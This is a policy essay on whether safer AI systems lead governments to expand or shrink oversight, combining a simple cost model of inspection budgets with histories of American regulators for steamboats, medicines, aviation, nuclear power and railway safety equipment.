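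The Chinese and European cases suggest that governments will regulate a prominent new technology without much prompting, but they don't show that governments will pay for expert inspection of the most capable models, which is where the advocates claim to have made a difference. If the advocates are right, AI could become much more widely used without much growth in that kind of oversight, unless an organised group demands it. Official concern also hasn't grown steadily with AI's importance. Lawfare reports that the leaders of the G7, a group of large rich democracies, gave much less space to AI's global risks in their 2025 statement than in earlier documents.

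### Verifiable systems are cheaper to inspect

An inspector can test an AI model on only a tiny fraction of the requests that users might make. Dalrymple points out that a test can reveal a problem, but gives very little confidence that there isn't one if it finds nothing. A government can therefore spend a lot on testing and learn little about whether a model is safe, which is a reason to spend the money on something else.

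A proof covers every case in its specification, and it is easy to check even though it may be very hard to find. Tegmark and Omohundro describe a proof checker of only 300 lines of code that can handle the standard foundations of mathematics. A regulator could make the developer pay for finding the proof, and would then only have to check it.

This would help most where governments lack experts. *Position: Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance* (2024) argues that gaps in tools and skilled staff limit what governments can achieve through AI regulation, and can even make it counterproductive. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023) expresses doubt that governments can quickly build the expertise to evaluate AI reliably. Atlas Computing's paper on formal verification says that AI tools could let people with far less specialised knowledge audit systems.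 A small country that could never recruit a laboratory of AI researchers might then run a useful inspectorate.

But cheaper checking may also mean a smaller regulator. When it launched, Atlas Computing said that efficient, transparent automation could reduce the burden regulators impose, and that this should appeal even to people who want faster AI progress. That is a reason to expect less opposition to checking, but not bigger budgets. In Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme, powerful hardware would run only programs with a proof that they complied with the standards, so most enforcement would need no inspectors.

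Some skilled work would remain. Ammann notes that as machines take over the proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions behind them, which people still have to audit. People also need grounds to believe that the proof applies to the actual system. The two clerks at the imaginary Floodgate Inspectorate could run a proof checker, but they couldn't tell whether the specification omitted the case where both floodgates open at once.

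### Expectations can rise as harm falls

People judge a danger partly by what they are used to. In a town where a river floods the streets every spring, residents respond to a stuck floodgate by moving their carpets upstairs and think little more about it. After thirty dry years, the same stuck gate could lead to an angry public meeting and a demand for inspectors. Accidents have become rarer, but each one produces more demand for oversight. Total demand rises only if people's expectations rise faster than accidents fall.

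A new safeguard can also change what people accept as proof. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* holds that, even with evaluations, powerful future AI should not be presumed safe until proven unsafe. The opposite standard, unsafe until proven safe, is easier to insist on once developers can provide such proof.

These ideas are plausible, but there is little direct evidence for them in AI policy. In a 2024 post in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett wrote that societies tend to overregulate technology and that he struggled to name one that was clearly underregulated. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied with synthetic biology and AI as examples. Barnett's impression would fit a world of rising expectations, but overregulation could have many causes, and his impression doesn't show that safety was one of them.

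It is hard to find a source that fully states the argument that safer systems bring more oversight. Dalrymple writes about cooperation between countries, Atlas Computing about the burden of regulation, and Barnett about the growing importance of AI. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) observes that research on certifying AI systems leaves open who will make developers submit to certification. AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* suggests that tax credits for safety research and government purchases of verified systems could help make stronger measures possible later. *Affirmative safety* comes closest, but it says only that government may need to require a safe method, not that government will require one or pay anyone to check. The full argument seems to be an inference from these partial ones.

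### How safety can reduce oversight

Governments can become complacent even when systems are no safer, because a run of luck looks the same as an improvement in safety. Suppose a system has a 5 per cent chance of a disaster each year. It has a 60 per cent chance of getting through ten years without one. If engineers halve the yearly risk, that chance rises to 78 per cent, so ten years without a disaster are only weak evidence that the risk has halved. But a legislator who has approved ten years of inspection budgets and seen no disaster may feel confident that some of the money could go elsewhere.

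The loss of focusing events matters more for inspectorates that don't exist yet. A campaigner may have a good proposal and willing allies but no recent disaster to make a legislature act. The problem is worse if safeguards prevent small accidents but not large ones. Suppose a technology causes ten accidents a year that cost $5 million each, and has a 1 per cent chance each year of a disaster that costs $5 billion. Each kind of harm costs $50 million a year on average. A safeguard that stops all the small accidents halves the expected harm but removes nearly all the visible harm. The danger of a $5 billion disaster is unchanged, but there is now a 90 per cent chance that the next decade will pass without any accident.

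*AI Regulation is Unsafe* argues that governments lack strong incentives to deal with misalignment, meaning AI that acts on its own against human interests, and that this is a reason to keep AI out of government control. Someone who wants more oversight could agree that the incentives are weak and worry that they would be even weaker without small accidents to prompt governments to act.

A good record can also be used to argue for lighter rules. In the same 2024 post, Barnett wrote that OpenAI's GPT-4 already seemed more law-abiding, thoughtful and ethical than a large fraction of humans. He took this as evidence that making AI follow human values would be fairly easy, which was one reason he was less likely to support heavy regulation. He acknowledged that GPT-4's behaviour doesn't settle how smarter systems will behave, but thought people could use each aligned model to help align a slightly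 smarter one. Greenblatt answered that experiments in which weaker models supervised stronger ones had mostly failed to show that such a chain works.

Barnett therefore expected governments to respond strongly to AI, but also argued from its good behaviour that they should do less. These views are consistent, but they show how a good record can weaken support for oversight even as a technology becomes more important. Sometimes a good record does justify less oversight, and an inspectorate that keeps its full budget after the danger has gone wastes money. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* proposes rules that tighten automatically if AI advances rapidly and relax if progress slows. The rules would then depend on what AI can do, and would not loosen because of a decade of good luck.

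Firms can also restrain themselves first to reduce oversight, as in Egorov and Harstad's model. CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, grants that voluntary measures often move faster than government but argues that they are not enough. It says competition can push firms to compromise on safety, and firms may lack the legitimacy to decide for everyone. CeSIA wants national rules to build on voluntary measures, so the same company safeguard could either serve as a basis for a law or give governments a reason not to pass one.

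Governments can still build the capacity for oversight when safer systems head off new rules. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) recommend that governments avoid overregulation for now while building the ability to regulate competently if the need becomes clear. A government that took this advice could let companies follow their own safeguards and still hire people who would notice if those safeguards failed. The difficulty is political, since a legislature that sees no need for rules may not want to pay for people who could enforce them.

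### A model of how much to spend

A simple calculation helps to show when each argument wins. The numbers are invented for illustration, and money is in millions of dollars a year. The expected harm without inspection is:

*B* = number of uses × chance of harm per use × cost of harm

If the government spends *k* on inspection, it removes a share 1 − exp(−*ak*) of this harm. The number *a* measures how effective inspection is. When *a* is 0.02, each extra million removes about 2 per cent of the harm that is left. The government wants the lowest total of remaining harm and inspection costs:

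*B* exp(−*ak*) + *k*

It should keep spending until another million prevents only a million in harm. This gives the best level of spending:

*k*\* = ln(*aB*)/*a* if *aB* is greater than 1, and otherwise zero

The condition makes sense because the first million spent on oversight prevents about *aB* million in harm. If *aB* is below 1, even that first million prevents less than a million in harm.

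| Situation | *B* | *a* | Best spending | Harm left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 0.02 | 35 | 50 |
| Chance of harm halves | 50 | 0.02 | 0 | 50 |
| Chance of harm halves, use doubles | 100 | 0.02 | 35 | 50 |
| Chance of harm halves, use quadruples | 200 | 0.02 | 69 | 50 |
| Inspection is half as effective as at the start | 100 | 0.01 | 0 | 100 |
| Inspection is four times as effective as at the start | 100 | 0.08 | 26 | 12.5 |
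| Chance of harm halves, inspection is twice as effective | 50 | 0.04 | 17 | 25 |

Halving the chance of harm is enough to eliminate the inspectorate if nothing else changes. If use also doubles, spending stays at $35 million. The safer system justifies more inspection than before only if use more than doubles. A move into more critical work has the same effect as more use, because the formula gives the same result for four times the cost per accident as for four times as many uses. Rising expectations would have a similar effect by increasing the value people place on avoiding each accident.

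Better verification first raises spending on inspection, then lowers it. When *a* is 0.01, the first million spent on inspection prevents just under a million in harm, so inspection is not worth funding. At 0.02, the first million prevents almost two million in harm, and an inspectorate that costs $35 million becomes worthwhile. Spending peaks at about $37 million when *a* is 0.027, then falls because each million prevents so much harm that there is soon little left to prevent. At 0.08, the inspectorate costs $26 million and prevents seven-eighths of the harm.

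Improvements in verification can therefore lead a government to create an inspectorate and later shrink it. Better tools could increase the budget where inspection barely works and reduce it where inspection already works well. In the second case, the falling budget is a misleading measure of oversight, because the government can find and prevent more than it could before.

The model gives the best level of spending for a government that cares equally about a dollar of harm and a dollar of its own money. Many governments don't behave this way, and in Stigler's theory they would care more about the industry. The model also leaves out the cost of setting up an agency, which would keep the best level of spending at zero until *aB* was some way above 1.

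### When politicians act on perceived harm

No official can observe *B*, so legislators guess it from accident reports, expert advice, company statements and the news, and set the budget based on that guess.

Spending on oversight can change even when the technology stays the same, because legislators' beliefs about its risk change. Suppose the starting figures are correct, so the best inspectorate costs $35 million and leaves $50 million in expected harm, a total of $85 million. After a quiet decade, legislators wrongly believe that the chance of harm has halved. They spend nothing, and the country bears the full $100 million in expected harm. If a frightening accident then makes them believe that the chance is twice its true level, they spend $69 million. That cuts the expected harm to $25 million, but the total is $94 million, which is $9 million more than necessary.

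An effective inspectorate can even lead a legislature to abolish it. In the starting case, inspectors reduce harm from $100 million to $50 million. A legislator who sees only the $50 million, and assumes it is the harm that would occur without inspectors, will calculate that the best budget is zero. This result doesn't depend on the numbers chosen, because the best level of spending always leaves 1/*a* in harm, and the formula gives a budget of zero for harm of exactly that size. If the legislature acts on the mistake, harm returns to $100 million and inspectors are again worth funding.

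Verification can help officials avoid this mistake if the inspectorate reports what it found and stopped. Legislators who see a list of forty dangerous faults that inspectors caught before release can learn something about what would happen without inspectors. Voluntary safeguards that nobody outside the company can check strengthen the case for inspection much less, because they can lower perceived harm without lowering actual harm and don't make inspection more effective.

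## Case histories of regulators built after disasters or at industry's request

A disaster can change in a day how much harm legislators think a technology does. American steamboats, medicines, aeroplanes and nuclear power stations all had accidents and eventually came under federal inspection, but disasters alone do not explain how that happened. The four histories differ in who asked for action, how long it took, what the government already knew about the technology, and whether it provided money and inspectors after the law passed.

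### Steamboats

Steamboat boiler explosions began killing many people in 1816, when the *Washington* exploded on the Ohio River. Congress discussed the explosions after another in New York harbour in 1824 but passed no law. In 1848 the commissioner of patents counted 233 explosions since 1816, with more than 2,500 deaths.

The federal government knew little about boilers, so after an explosion at Memphis killed about 50 people in 1830, the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific and technical society in Philadelphia, to run experiments. The institute reported in 1836 that most explosions had preventable causes, such as low water and badly kept safety valves, and proposed a law. Presidents Jackson and Van Buren both asked Congress to act. Boat owners objected, and some members of Congress doubted that the government could interfere so far with private property. In April 1838 the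 *Moselle* blew up at Cincinnati, killing roughly 150 people, and Congress passed an act that July.

The 1838 act was weak. Owners had to have their boilers inspected every six months, but the act set no test for the inspectors to apply. Judges appointed the inspectors, and the owner paid them $5 per inspection. Owners also had to employ skilled engineers, a term the act did not define. The main risk owners faced under the act was a lawsuit, since a court would treat an explosion as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise. In Glaeser and Shleifer's terms, Congress had relied mostly on liability and very little on inspection.

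After a further run of deadly explosions, Congress tried again in August 1852. This time the government hired nine supervising inspectors on federal salaries, with local inspectors under them. The inspectors tested boilers under water pressure, licensed pilots and engineers, and could revoke those licences. The United States thus had a working inspection service 36 years after the *Washington* explosion and 14 years after Congress's first attempt to address the problem. Even with this service in place, a boiler explosion on the *Sultana* killed more than 1,000 people in 1865.

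### Medicines

With medicines, the expertise came before the law. The Department of Agriculture employed chemists, and Harvey Wiley, their chief from 1883, campaigned for more than 20 years against adulterated food and fraudulent remedies. Members of Congress had been introducing food and drug bills since 1879. Doctors, women's clubs, state chemists and journalists supported them, and public disgust at the conditions described in *The Jungle*, Upton Sinclair's 1906 novel about the Chicago meatpackers, helped get one passed that June.

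A 1902 law on vaccines and antitoxins followed a disaster in St Louis, where contaminated antitoxin gave 13 children fatal tetanus. No single medicine disaster led to the broader 1906 act. It banned adulteration and false labels, and Wiley's bureau grew several-fold in the next few years to enforce it, but a company could still sell a new medicine without testing it.

The bureau's successor, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), backed a stronger bill that went before Congress in 1933 but stalled for years. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company dissolved sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, in a poisonous solvent and sold it as an "elixir". More than 100 people died, many of them children. Selling a poisonous medicine was not in itself illegal, and the FDA could seize the product only because "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not. Nearly all of the agency's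 239 field inspectors and chemists searched for the bottles, and they recovered most of the supply. In June 1938 Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

The third law followed a drug disaster that happened mostly outside the United States. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, chiefly over its prices, and his bill was in trouble by the summer of 1962. In July newspapers reported that an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had held up approval of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad and about 17 in the United States. In October Congress required companies to prove that their drugs worked and to wait for the FDA's approval. Previously, an application took effect automatically unless the agency objected.

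Carpenter's theory of reputation fits this case well, because the FDA gained power from a harm it had largely prevented. It could prevent that harm only because Congress had already funded someone to read the drug's application. Thalidomide explains the FDA's new powers better than its size. A citizens' committee had called in 1955 for the agency to expand three- to fourfold, and Congress had begun to enlarge it well before anyone in Washington worried about thalidomide.

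### Aviation

In the early 1920s an American could buy an old army aeroplane and sell rides in it without a federal licence. Travelling stunt pilots crashed often, and people who hoped to build airlines thought the crashes were ruining their market, so they asked for federal regulation. Herbert Hoover, the commerce secretary, agreed, and after several years of failed bills Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in May 1926.

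A careful company has good reason to ask for a regulator to inspect its careless rivals if one company's accident can scare customers away from the whole industry. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) says that people have long seen safety as necessary for commercial air travel to be viable, which aligned the industry's interests with the public's. The paper describes the same spillover in food. After contaminated baby formula put thousands of Chinese babies in hospital in 2008, buyers distrusted Chinese milk in general for at least a decade.

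The argument is weaker where the customer is not the person at risk. Early airlines could count on passengers to demand safety because the passengers themselves were in danger. An AI company can't count on this, because someone who uses its model to write software may lose nothing if a stranger uses the same model to attack a hospital, and so may not switch to another company. The company could still want regulation for other reasons.

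The government already had some expertise from military flying, the airmail and a federal research committee on aeronautics. The 1926 act added a branch of the Commerce Department to license pilots, certify aircraft and investigate accidents. It also committed the government to helping with beacons and other navigation aids, which the industry welcomed. But the act did not limit how many airlines could fly a route. The barriers to entry that Stigler criticized came in 1938, after a 1935 crash killed a senator and drew Congress's attention to the weaknesses of the existing regulator. The early request for safety rules therefore looks more like an attempt to win customers than to shut out competitors.

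The US Federal Aviation Agency was created in 1958 after several fatal mid-air collisions. On 30 June 1956, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people. They were flying in airspace where pilots, rather than controllers, were responsible for keeping aircraft apart. President Eisenhower had already appointed an adviser that February to plan better air traffic facilities. After the collision, Congress provided more money for radar and controllers, and in 1957 it set up a temporary board to modernise the airways. Two collisions between military jets and airliners killed another 61 people in the spring of 1958, and Eisenhower signed the act creating the agency that August. The agency took over an existing organisation, along with its controllers and inspectors.

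### Nuclear power before Three Mile Island

Nuclear power started as a government monopoly. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which Congress created in 1946, made weapons and controlled the technology. A 1954 act let private companies build reactors. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, the official history of the AEC's successor, say that Congress was motivated more by fear of falling behind the Soviet Union and Britain than by a shortage of energy. The act required the AEC both to promote nuclear power and to protect the public from its hazards.

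The AEC thus had far more expertise than the government of 1838, but it also had a motive to regulate lightly. One commissioner, Willard Libby, said in 1955 that the great hazard was unnecessary regulation killing the technology at birth. The good record of the AEC's own experimental reactors made officials confident that they could solve the safety problems, though Walker and Wellock point out that this experience offered little guidance on some important questions. This is one of the clearer historical examples of observed safety encouraging lighter oversight. In 1956 the AEC let a group of utilities start building a fast breeder reactor on Lake Erie despite its own safety advisers' reservations, and some of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966.

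By the early 1970s critics were attacking the AEC over radiation limits, emergency cooling and waste. In 1971 the agency proposed cutting the permitted radiation releases from plants by a factor of about 100, which annoyed the industry and failed to satisfy the critics. That July a federal court ruled that the AEC was making a mockery of environmental law. The agency's hearings on emergency cooling took 135 days and exposed disagreements among its own experts.

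These disputes strengthened the case for a separate regulator, an idea that dated from the 1950s. According to Walker and Wellock, the energy crisis of 1973–74 made it urgent. President Nixon asked Congress for an agency that would concentrate on licensing plants and presumably do it faster. In 1974, when no accident at a commercial plant had killed members of the public, Congress split the AEC and created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The change could appeal both to Nixon, who wanted more reactors, and to critics concerned about safety.

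The NRC opened in January 1975, and the first serious accident under its oversight came two months later. At the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, a technician checking for air leaks with a lit candle set fire to the insulation around electrical cables. The fire burned for more than seven hours and nearly disabled one reactor's safety equipment. It came too late to explain the agency's creation, but according to an NRC timeline, it led to a series of new fire protection rules.

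### Three Mile Island and the resident inspectors

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misunderstood what was happening and reduced the emergency cooling to a trickle, and about half of the reactor's core melted. The containment held, and fewer than 20 curies of radioactive iodine escaped out of 66 million in the reactor, but about 144,000 people left the area. According to Walker and Wellock, studies over the next two decades found no increase in cancer attributable to the accident.

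The NRC responded with stricter operator training and licensing, a new office to study malfunctions at working plants, and more research on severe accidents. It also assigned more resident inspectors, who are NRC staff working full time at a single plant. Some accounts describe these inspectors as a result of the accident.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had resident inspectors at nuclear plants before the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. The NRC's *Celebrating 50 Years of the Resident Inspector Program* dates the first one to a 1974 pilot by the Atomic Energy Commission. *Placing Resident Inspectors at Nuclear Powerplant Sites*, a 1979 report to the Senate by the government's auditors, the GAO, describes a two-year trial that began in June 1974, with two inspectors covering four sites. An internal study recommended a permanent programme in April 1977, and the commissioners approved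 it. The NRC's account says the programme began in 1978, and Walker and Wellock correctly write that the agency "expanded" it after the accident.

The programme was created because inspectors based in five regional offices spent only about a quarter of their time at the plants and relied heavily on the owners' paperwork. GAO's *Quality Assurance in the Construction of Nuclear Powerplants* (1981) notes that its auditors had also found in September 1978 that NRC inspectors did little independent testing of construction work. The decision to put inspectors in the plants therefore came from a trial and a recognised weakness. No disaster forced it, although the Browns Ferry fire was recent.

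The accident changed the scale and speed of the programme. The original plan required candidates to have at least 18 months' experience at the NRC. GAO reports that after Three Mile Island the agency came under "extreme pressure" to expand faster than it had intended, and warns against sending underqualified people. Resident inspectors bound for plants with pressurised water reactors, the type at Three Mile Island, trained only on a Westinghouse simulator, even if another company had designed the reactor they would inspect. Some inspectors already in post complained that routine record checks left them little time to look for real problems.

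The accident slowed the programme at first. The NRC had wanted 49 resident inspectors on site by the end of September 1979 but had 40, partly because it had diverted staff to deal with Three Mile Island. It had 57 by the end of November and planned to have 157 ten months later. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s First-line Nuclear Defenders* says that every operating plant site had resident inspectors by 1981.

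The NRC's budget also rose. Its *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 1981* (1980) lists $327 million for fiscal 1979, an estimated $417 million for 1980 and a request for $468 million for 1981, a rise of 43 per cent in two years. Spending on inspection and enforcement rose by 57 per cent, from $34 million to $54 million. The agency attributed the increases mainly to Three Mile Island.

Some of this growth would have happened anyway. The 1980 figure includes a special supplement of $49 million and about $5 million for a pay rise, but the budget would still have grown by 11 per cent without them. The agency had also been growing before the accident. OpenTheBooks, a group that campaigns for transparency in public spending, lists outlays of $180 million in 1976, $271 million in 1978, $309 million in 1979 and $417 million in 1981. Outlays therefore grew by 51 per cent in the two years to 1978 and by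 35 per cent in the two years to 1981. Most of the later increase was inflation, since prices rose by about a quarter over those two years.

The comparison somewhat understates the accident's effect, because a new agency grows quickly from a small start and the NRC had other reasons to grow in the 1970s. In 1979 the country had 70 licensed plants and another 98 reactors under construction. But the comparison still shows that a chart starting in the year of a disaster can easily exaggerate the disaster's effect. The inspection budget and the number of resident inspectors are better evidence of the accident's effect than the agency's total spending.

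### Deaths, delays and resources

| Law or decision | Harm beforehand | Delay | Money and inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat act, 1838 | About 150 deaths on the *Moselle*, after many earlier explosions | 22 years from the *Washington*, 10 weeks from the *Moselle* | Owners paid inspectors $5 a time |
| Steamboat act, 1852 | Over 2,500 deaths from 1816 to 1848, and more afterwards | 14 years from the first act | Nine supervising inspectors on federal salaries, plus local inspectors |
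| Food and drug act, 1906 | No single medicine disaster | 27 years from the 1879 bill | Existing bureau grew several-fold |
| Drug safety act, 1938 | More than 100 deaths | About 8 months from the deaths, 5 years from the first bill | FDA already had 239 field inspectors and chemists |
| Drug amendments, 1962 | Thousands of injured children abroad, about 17 in the United States | 3 months from the newspaper reports | FDA had been growing since the 1950s |
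| Air Commerce Act, 1926 | Frequent small crashes | Several years of failed bills | New branch of the Commerce Department |
| Federal Aviation Act, 1958 | 128 deaths in 1956 and 61 in 1958 | 26 months from the Grand Canyon | Extra money for radar and controllers came before the act |
| Split of the AEC, 1974 | No public deaths from accidents at commercial plants | About 20 years from the first proposals | Outlays rose from $180 million in 1976 to $271 million in 1978 |
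| NRC expansion, 1979 | Half a core melted, with no immediate deaths | Months | Budget rose from $327 million to a requested $468 million in two years, and residents from 40 to a planned 157 in one |

The death tolls predict very little about the government's response. Thalidomide and Three Mile Island did far less physical harm in the United States than steamboats did, yet the government responded to them much faster. By 1962 and 1979, it already had agencies that could take on new powers or money at once, whereas in 1838 it would have had to create one. A shocking event also seems to prompt action without many deaths if people believe they narrowly escaped something worse.

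In nearly every case, someone had prepared a plan before the event that got it adopted. The Franklin Institute had proposed a steamboat law two years before the *Moselle* exploded. The FDA's bill was four years old when the sulfanilamide deaths began, Kefauver's investigation predated the thalidomide scandal, and the NRC had already tried out resident inspectors. Kingdon's theory of policy windows would predict this pattern. The disasters mostly affected when a proposal passed and how strong it was.

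### Disasters that produced no regulator

All four sectors are in this comparison because they ended up with a regulator, so they can't show how often a disaster produces one. Suppose that 100 technologies have a serious disaster and 10 of them get a regulator within five years. Another 100 have no disaster, and 5 of them get a regulator anyway. Two-thirds of the 15 regulators would have followed a disaster, but a study of only those regulators would miss the 90 disasters that didn't lead to one.

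Congress never created a federal inspection service for factory steam boilers, even though they exploded and killed people just as boilers on boats did. Oversight came instead from state laws, insurance companies that inspected the boilers they insured, and a private engineering code. One likely reason is that Congress had clear power over navigation between states, while most lawyers of the time thought regulating factories was up to the states.

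In the same sectors, some accidents did not lead to a new law or agency. Steamboats exploded for 22 years before Congress passed any law on them. After fuel melted in the Lake Erie reactor in 1966, the government created no new agency, and the AEC kept both of its roles for another eight years. The comparison with Three Mile Island is imperfect, because the 1966 accident did much less damage and caused no mass evacuation. Still, a history of nuclear regulation that skips from 1954 to 1979 overstates the influence of accidents.

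A second problem with the lesson that disasters create regulators is that most of these disasters did not create one. The sulfanilamide deaths, the thalidomide scandal and Three Mile Island all enlarged existing agencies, and the Grand Canyon collision led to a reorganisation of one. Only the steamboat service of 1852 was a largely new inspectorate that Congress built in response to deaths. The expert bureaus behind the other laws came from agricultural chemistry, an industry's request and a weapons programme. The steamboat case, the slowest and deadliest of the four, may therefore be the most relevant precedent for a technology with no established overseer.

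The cases provide equally little evidence about the safer-systems expectation. In most of them, recorded harm or a frightening near miss came first, but that is to be expected in a sample chosen for its disasters. The 1926 act comes closest to an exception. Aviation was not yet safe, but its leaders wanted a way to prove to customers that some pilots and aircraft were safer than others, and this demand for verifiable safety led to inspectors.

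### What carries over from nuclear power to AI

Nuclear power is the most popular of these precedents among people who write about AI. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons from it. Some cover the first years after the discovery of fission, and others cover deterrence, international agencies or domestic safety rules. Hatz concludes that the analogy can be useful even though the technologies are very different, because researchers can use it to borrow concepts, identify approaches that fail and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss.

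The review included only works that discuss the nuclear case and make recommendations about AI. Writers who thought the comparison worthless would rarely have qualified, so the finding that it is useful partly reflects which works were selected. Hatz acknowledges that the underlying evidence is weak. The reviewed works warn that history offers no direct counterfactuals, that nuclear weapons are a single case, and that the historical record may be biased.

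Nuclear technology and AI both have civilian and military uses, both could do harm on a very large scale, and governments see both as a contest with rivals. Fear of losing a race led Congress to promote nuclear power in 1954 and to leave safety with the AEC, which also had to make the industry grow. A government that asks one office to help AI companies and to check their models could create the same conflict. Some works that Hatz reviews also recommend that a regulator have its own deep technical expertise, as the AEC did from the start.

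The AEC had this expertise because the government had created the nuclear industry. By contrast, private companies build frontier AI and employ many of the people who understand it, so a government has to hire experts and negotiate for access that the AEC already had. In this respect AI resembles steamboats, where the Treasury had to pay an outside institute to find out why boilers exploded.

The objects of inspection also differ. A reactor stays in one place and two inspectors can watch it for years, whereas developers change a model frequently, and copies can run almost anywhere once its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are released. Inspectors could work inside the few companies that train the most capable models, but they could not monitor every user. Several works in Hatz's review therefore propose controlling advanced chips, which are physical and come from a concentrated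 supply chain, much as nuclear regulators control uranium. Hatz notes that chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and that releasing a model's weights has no close nuclear equivalent.

Nuclear power also had a very public demonstration of its danger before the civilian industry existed. The works in Hatz's review contrast the reaction to Hiroshima with the present disagreement about how dangerous AI is. Yet Hiroshima did not produce the international regulator that many people wanted. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The plan failed amid Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty and Soviet suspicion that it would lock in America's lead. This failure may be the most important nuclear precedent for an international AI regulator.

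The newest group of works in the review looks at domestic safety regulation, and Hatz finds it quite optimistic. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, is typical in treating nuclear power and aviation as templates. Ortega proposes that AI companies report serious incidents within 24 hours to a government agency with the power to investigate and order improvements, on the grounds that the worst accidents in all three sectors could kill thousands of people. This is a reasonable argument for what the rules should be, but it gives little reason to expect a government to adopt them, since the size of the danger was a poor guide to when American governments acted.

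Speed is the hardest difference between nuclear power and AI to account for. The first American commercial nuclear plant opened in 1957. It took another 24 years to place resident inspectors at every operating site, and by then utilities had stopped ordering new reactors. Hatz observes that AI may change faster than researchers can work out which part of nuclear history applies to it.

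## What happened in other sectors when systems became safer

If safer technology leads governments to oversee more, history should contain cases in which engineers produced a working safeguard and closer oversight followed. Such cases exist, but the safeguard may not have caused the oversight. Suppose a locksmith invents a much better lock and the town council later requires every shop to fit one. If the council acted because the lock had become available, the lock was a cause of the rule. But if the lock had been on sale for ten years and a burglary prompted the council to act, the lock was only an enabling condition, meaning that the council couldn't have made the rule without it.

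Dates help show whether a safeguard causes a rule or only makes it possible. If it causes the rule, the rule should arrive soon after the safeguard starts to work, even if the harm has stayed the same. If it only makes the rule possible, the safeguard may go unused for years until a disaster or a change in politics. Disasters before the safeguard worked should not have led to such a rule, because regulators had nothing to require.

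### Brakes and couplers on American railways

In the 1880s, American railway workers still joined most freight cars by hand. A brakeman stood between two cars as they rolled together, guided an iron link into a socket and dropped in a pin. To slow the train, brakemen climbed along the roofs and turned a brake wheel on each car. The Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), the federal railway regulator, first compiled national accident figures in 1889. *Courting Risk* (Williams-Searle, 1999) reports that one in 117 trainmen, the men who ran the trains, had died at work in the previous year and one in 12 had been injured.

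Better equipment already existed. George Westinghouse patented an air brake in 1869, and by 1880 it was on 2,211 locomotives and 7,224 cars, according to Linda Hall Library's *Evolution of Couplers and Brakes on 19th Century Railroads*. It did not suit long freight trains until Westinghouse modified it around 1887. Aldrich, in *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*, dates Ely Janney's automatic coupler, which locked when two cars bumped together, to roughly the same time. Railways began installing both devices after 1888, partly because the devices raised productivity.

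The public had been calling for federal action since about 1870. In March 1893, about six years after the equipment became practical for freight trains, Congress passed *An act to promote the safety of employees and travelers upon railroads*, usually called the Safety Appliance Act. Casualties had been high all along, so the timing suggests that the equipment helped bring about the law. But the ICC was also new, its first statistics had just shown how dangerous the work was, and the railway unions were growing. All of this happened within a few years, and nobody can say with confidence how much each factor mattered.

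The coupler also created a problem that only a common rule could solve. Cars passed from one railway to another, so an automatic coupler was of little use if the next car had a different kind. Some states required automatic couplers but settled on different types. *Prevention of Railroad Accidents* (McChord, 1913), by an ICC commissioner, says that these laws had made things worse. A railway that disliked regulation could therefore still want a national standard. *The Federal Railroad Safety Program* (McDonald, 1993), a history published by the railways' later federal regulator, says that by 1891 almost everyone involved agreed that action was needed. In 1893, only about 0.3 million of the country's 1.3 million railway vehicles had automatic couplers.

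The act required brakes and couplers by January 1898 and set a penalty of $100 for each violation. Government lawyers were to sue offenders, and the ICC was to report any violations it learned of to those lawyers, but Congress provided no inspectors to look for violations. The ICC twice extended the deadline, finally to August 1900, because railways said they could not afford to take unequipped cars out of service during a depression. It appointed its first inspector in 1899, six years after the act. Congress later funded more, and by 1913 there were 31, or roughly one for every 77,000 locomotives and cars.

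McDonald gives yearly figures for trainmen killed and injured while coupling cars, from which the rates below follow.

| Year | Killed | Injured | Killed per 10,000 trainmen | Injured per 10,000 trainmen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1893 | 310 | 8,753 | 17 | 487 |
| 1897 | 147 | 4,698 | 9 | 291 |
| 1900 | 188 | 3,803 | 10 | 199 |
| 1902 | 141 | 2,457 | 6 | 109 |
| 1908 | 198 | 3,116 | 7 | 111 |

McChord's totals cover all railway employees and run to 1911. In 1893 coupling accidents killed 433 employees and injured 11,277. In 1911 they killed 209 and injured 2,966, although the number of vehicles had nearly doubled.

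Most of the fall in injuries came before the law was fully in force. The ICC's statistical year ended in June, so its figures for 1900 stop just before the August deadline. The law may still have caused much of the fall, because railways were fitting couplers ahead of the deadline. Inspections can't have, because the first inspectors had hardly started work. The depression also helped, since railways employed 11 per cent fewer trainmen in 1894 than in 1893 and presumably coupled fewer cars. British railways kept manual coupling, so comparing them with American railways gives a rough idea of how much the equipment helped. In Aldrich's figures, the death rate from coupling fell by 21 per cent among British trainmen between 1889 and 1901, and by 55 per cent among American ones.

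Inspection seems to have mattered more for keeping the equipment in working order. Inspectors found about 312 defective cars per 1,000 examined in 1904 and about 45 per 1,000 in 1911.

The events that followed the 1893 act are some of the best historical evidence for the safer-systems expectation. Unions that had seen the act work campaigned for more laws after 1900, and Congress passed acts on train brakes in 1903, ladders and handholds in 1910 and boilers in 1911. Aldrich thinks most of these did modest good, because they dealt with smaller risks. But the unions were responding to continuing danger as well as to the first act's success. Railway work still killed 4,534 employees in 1907.

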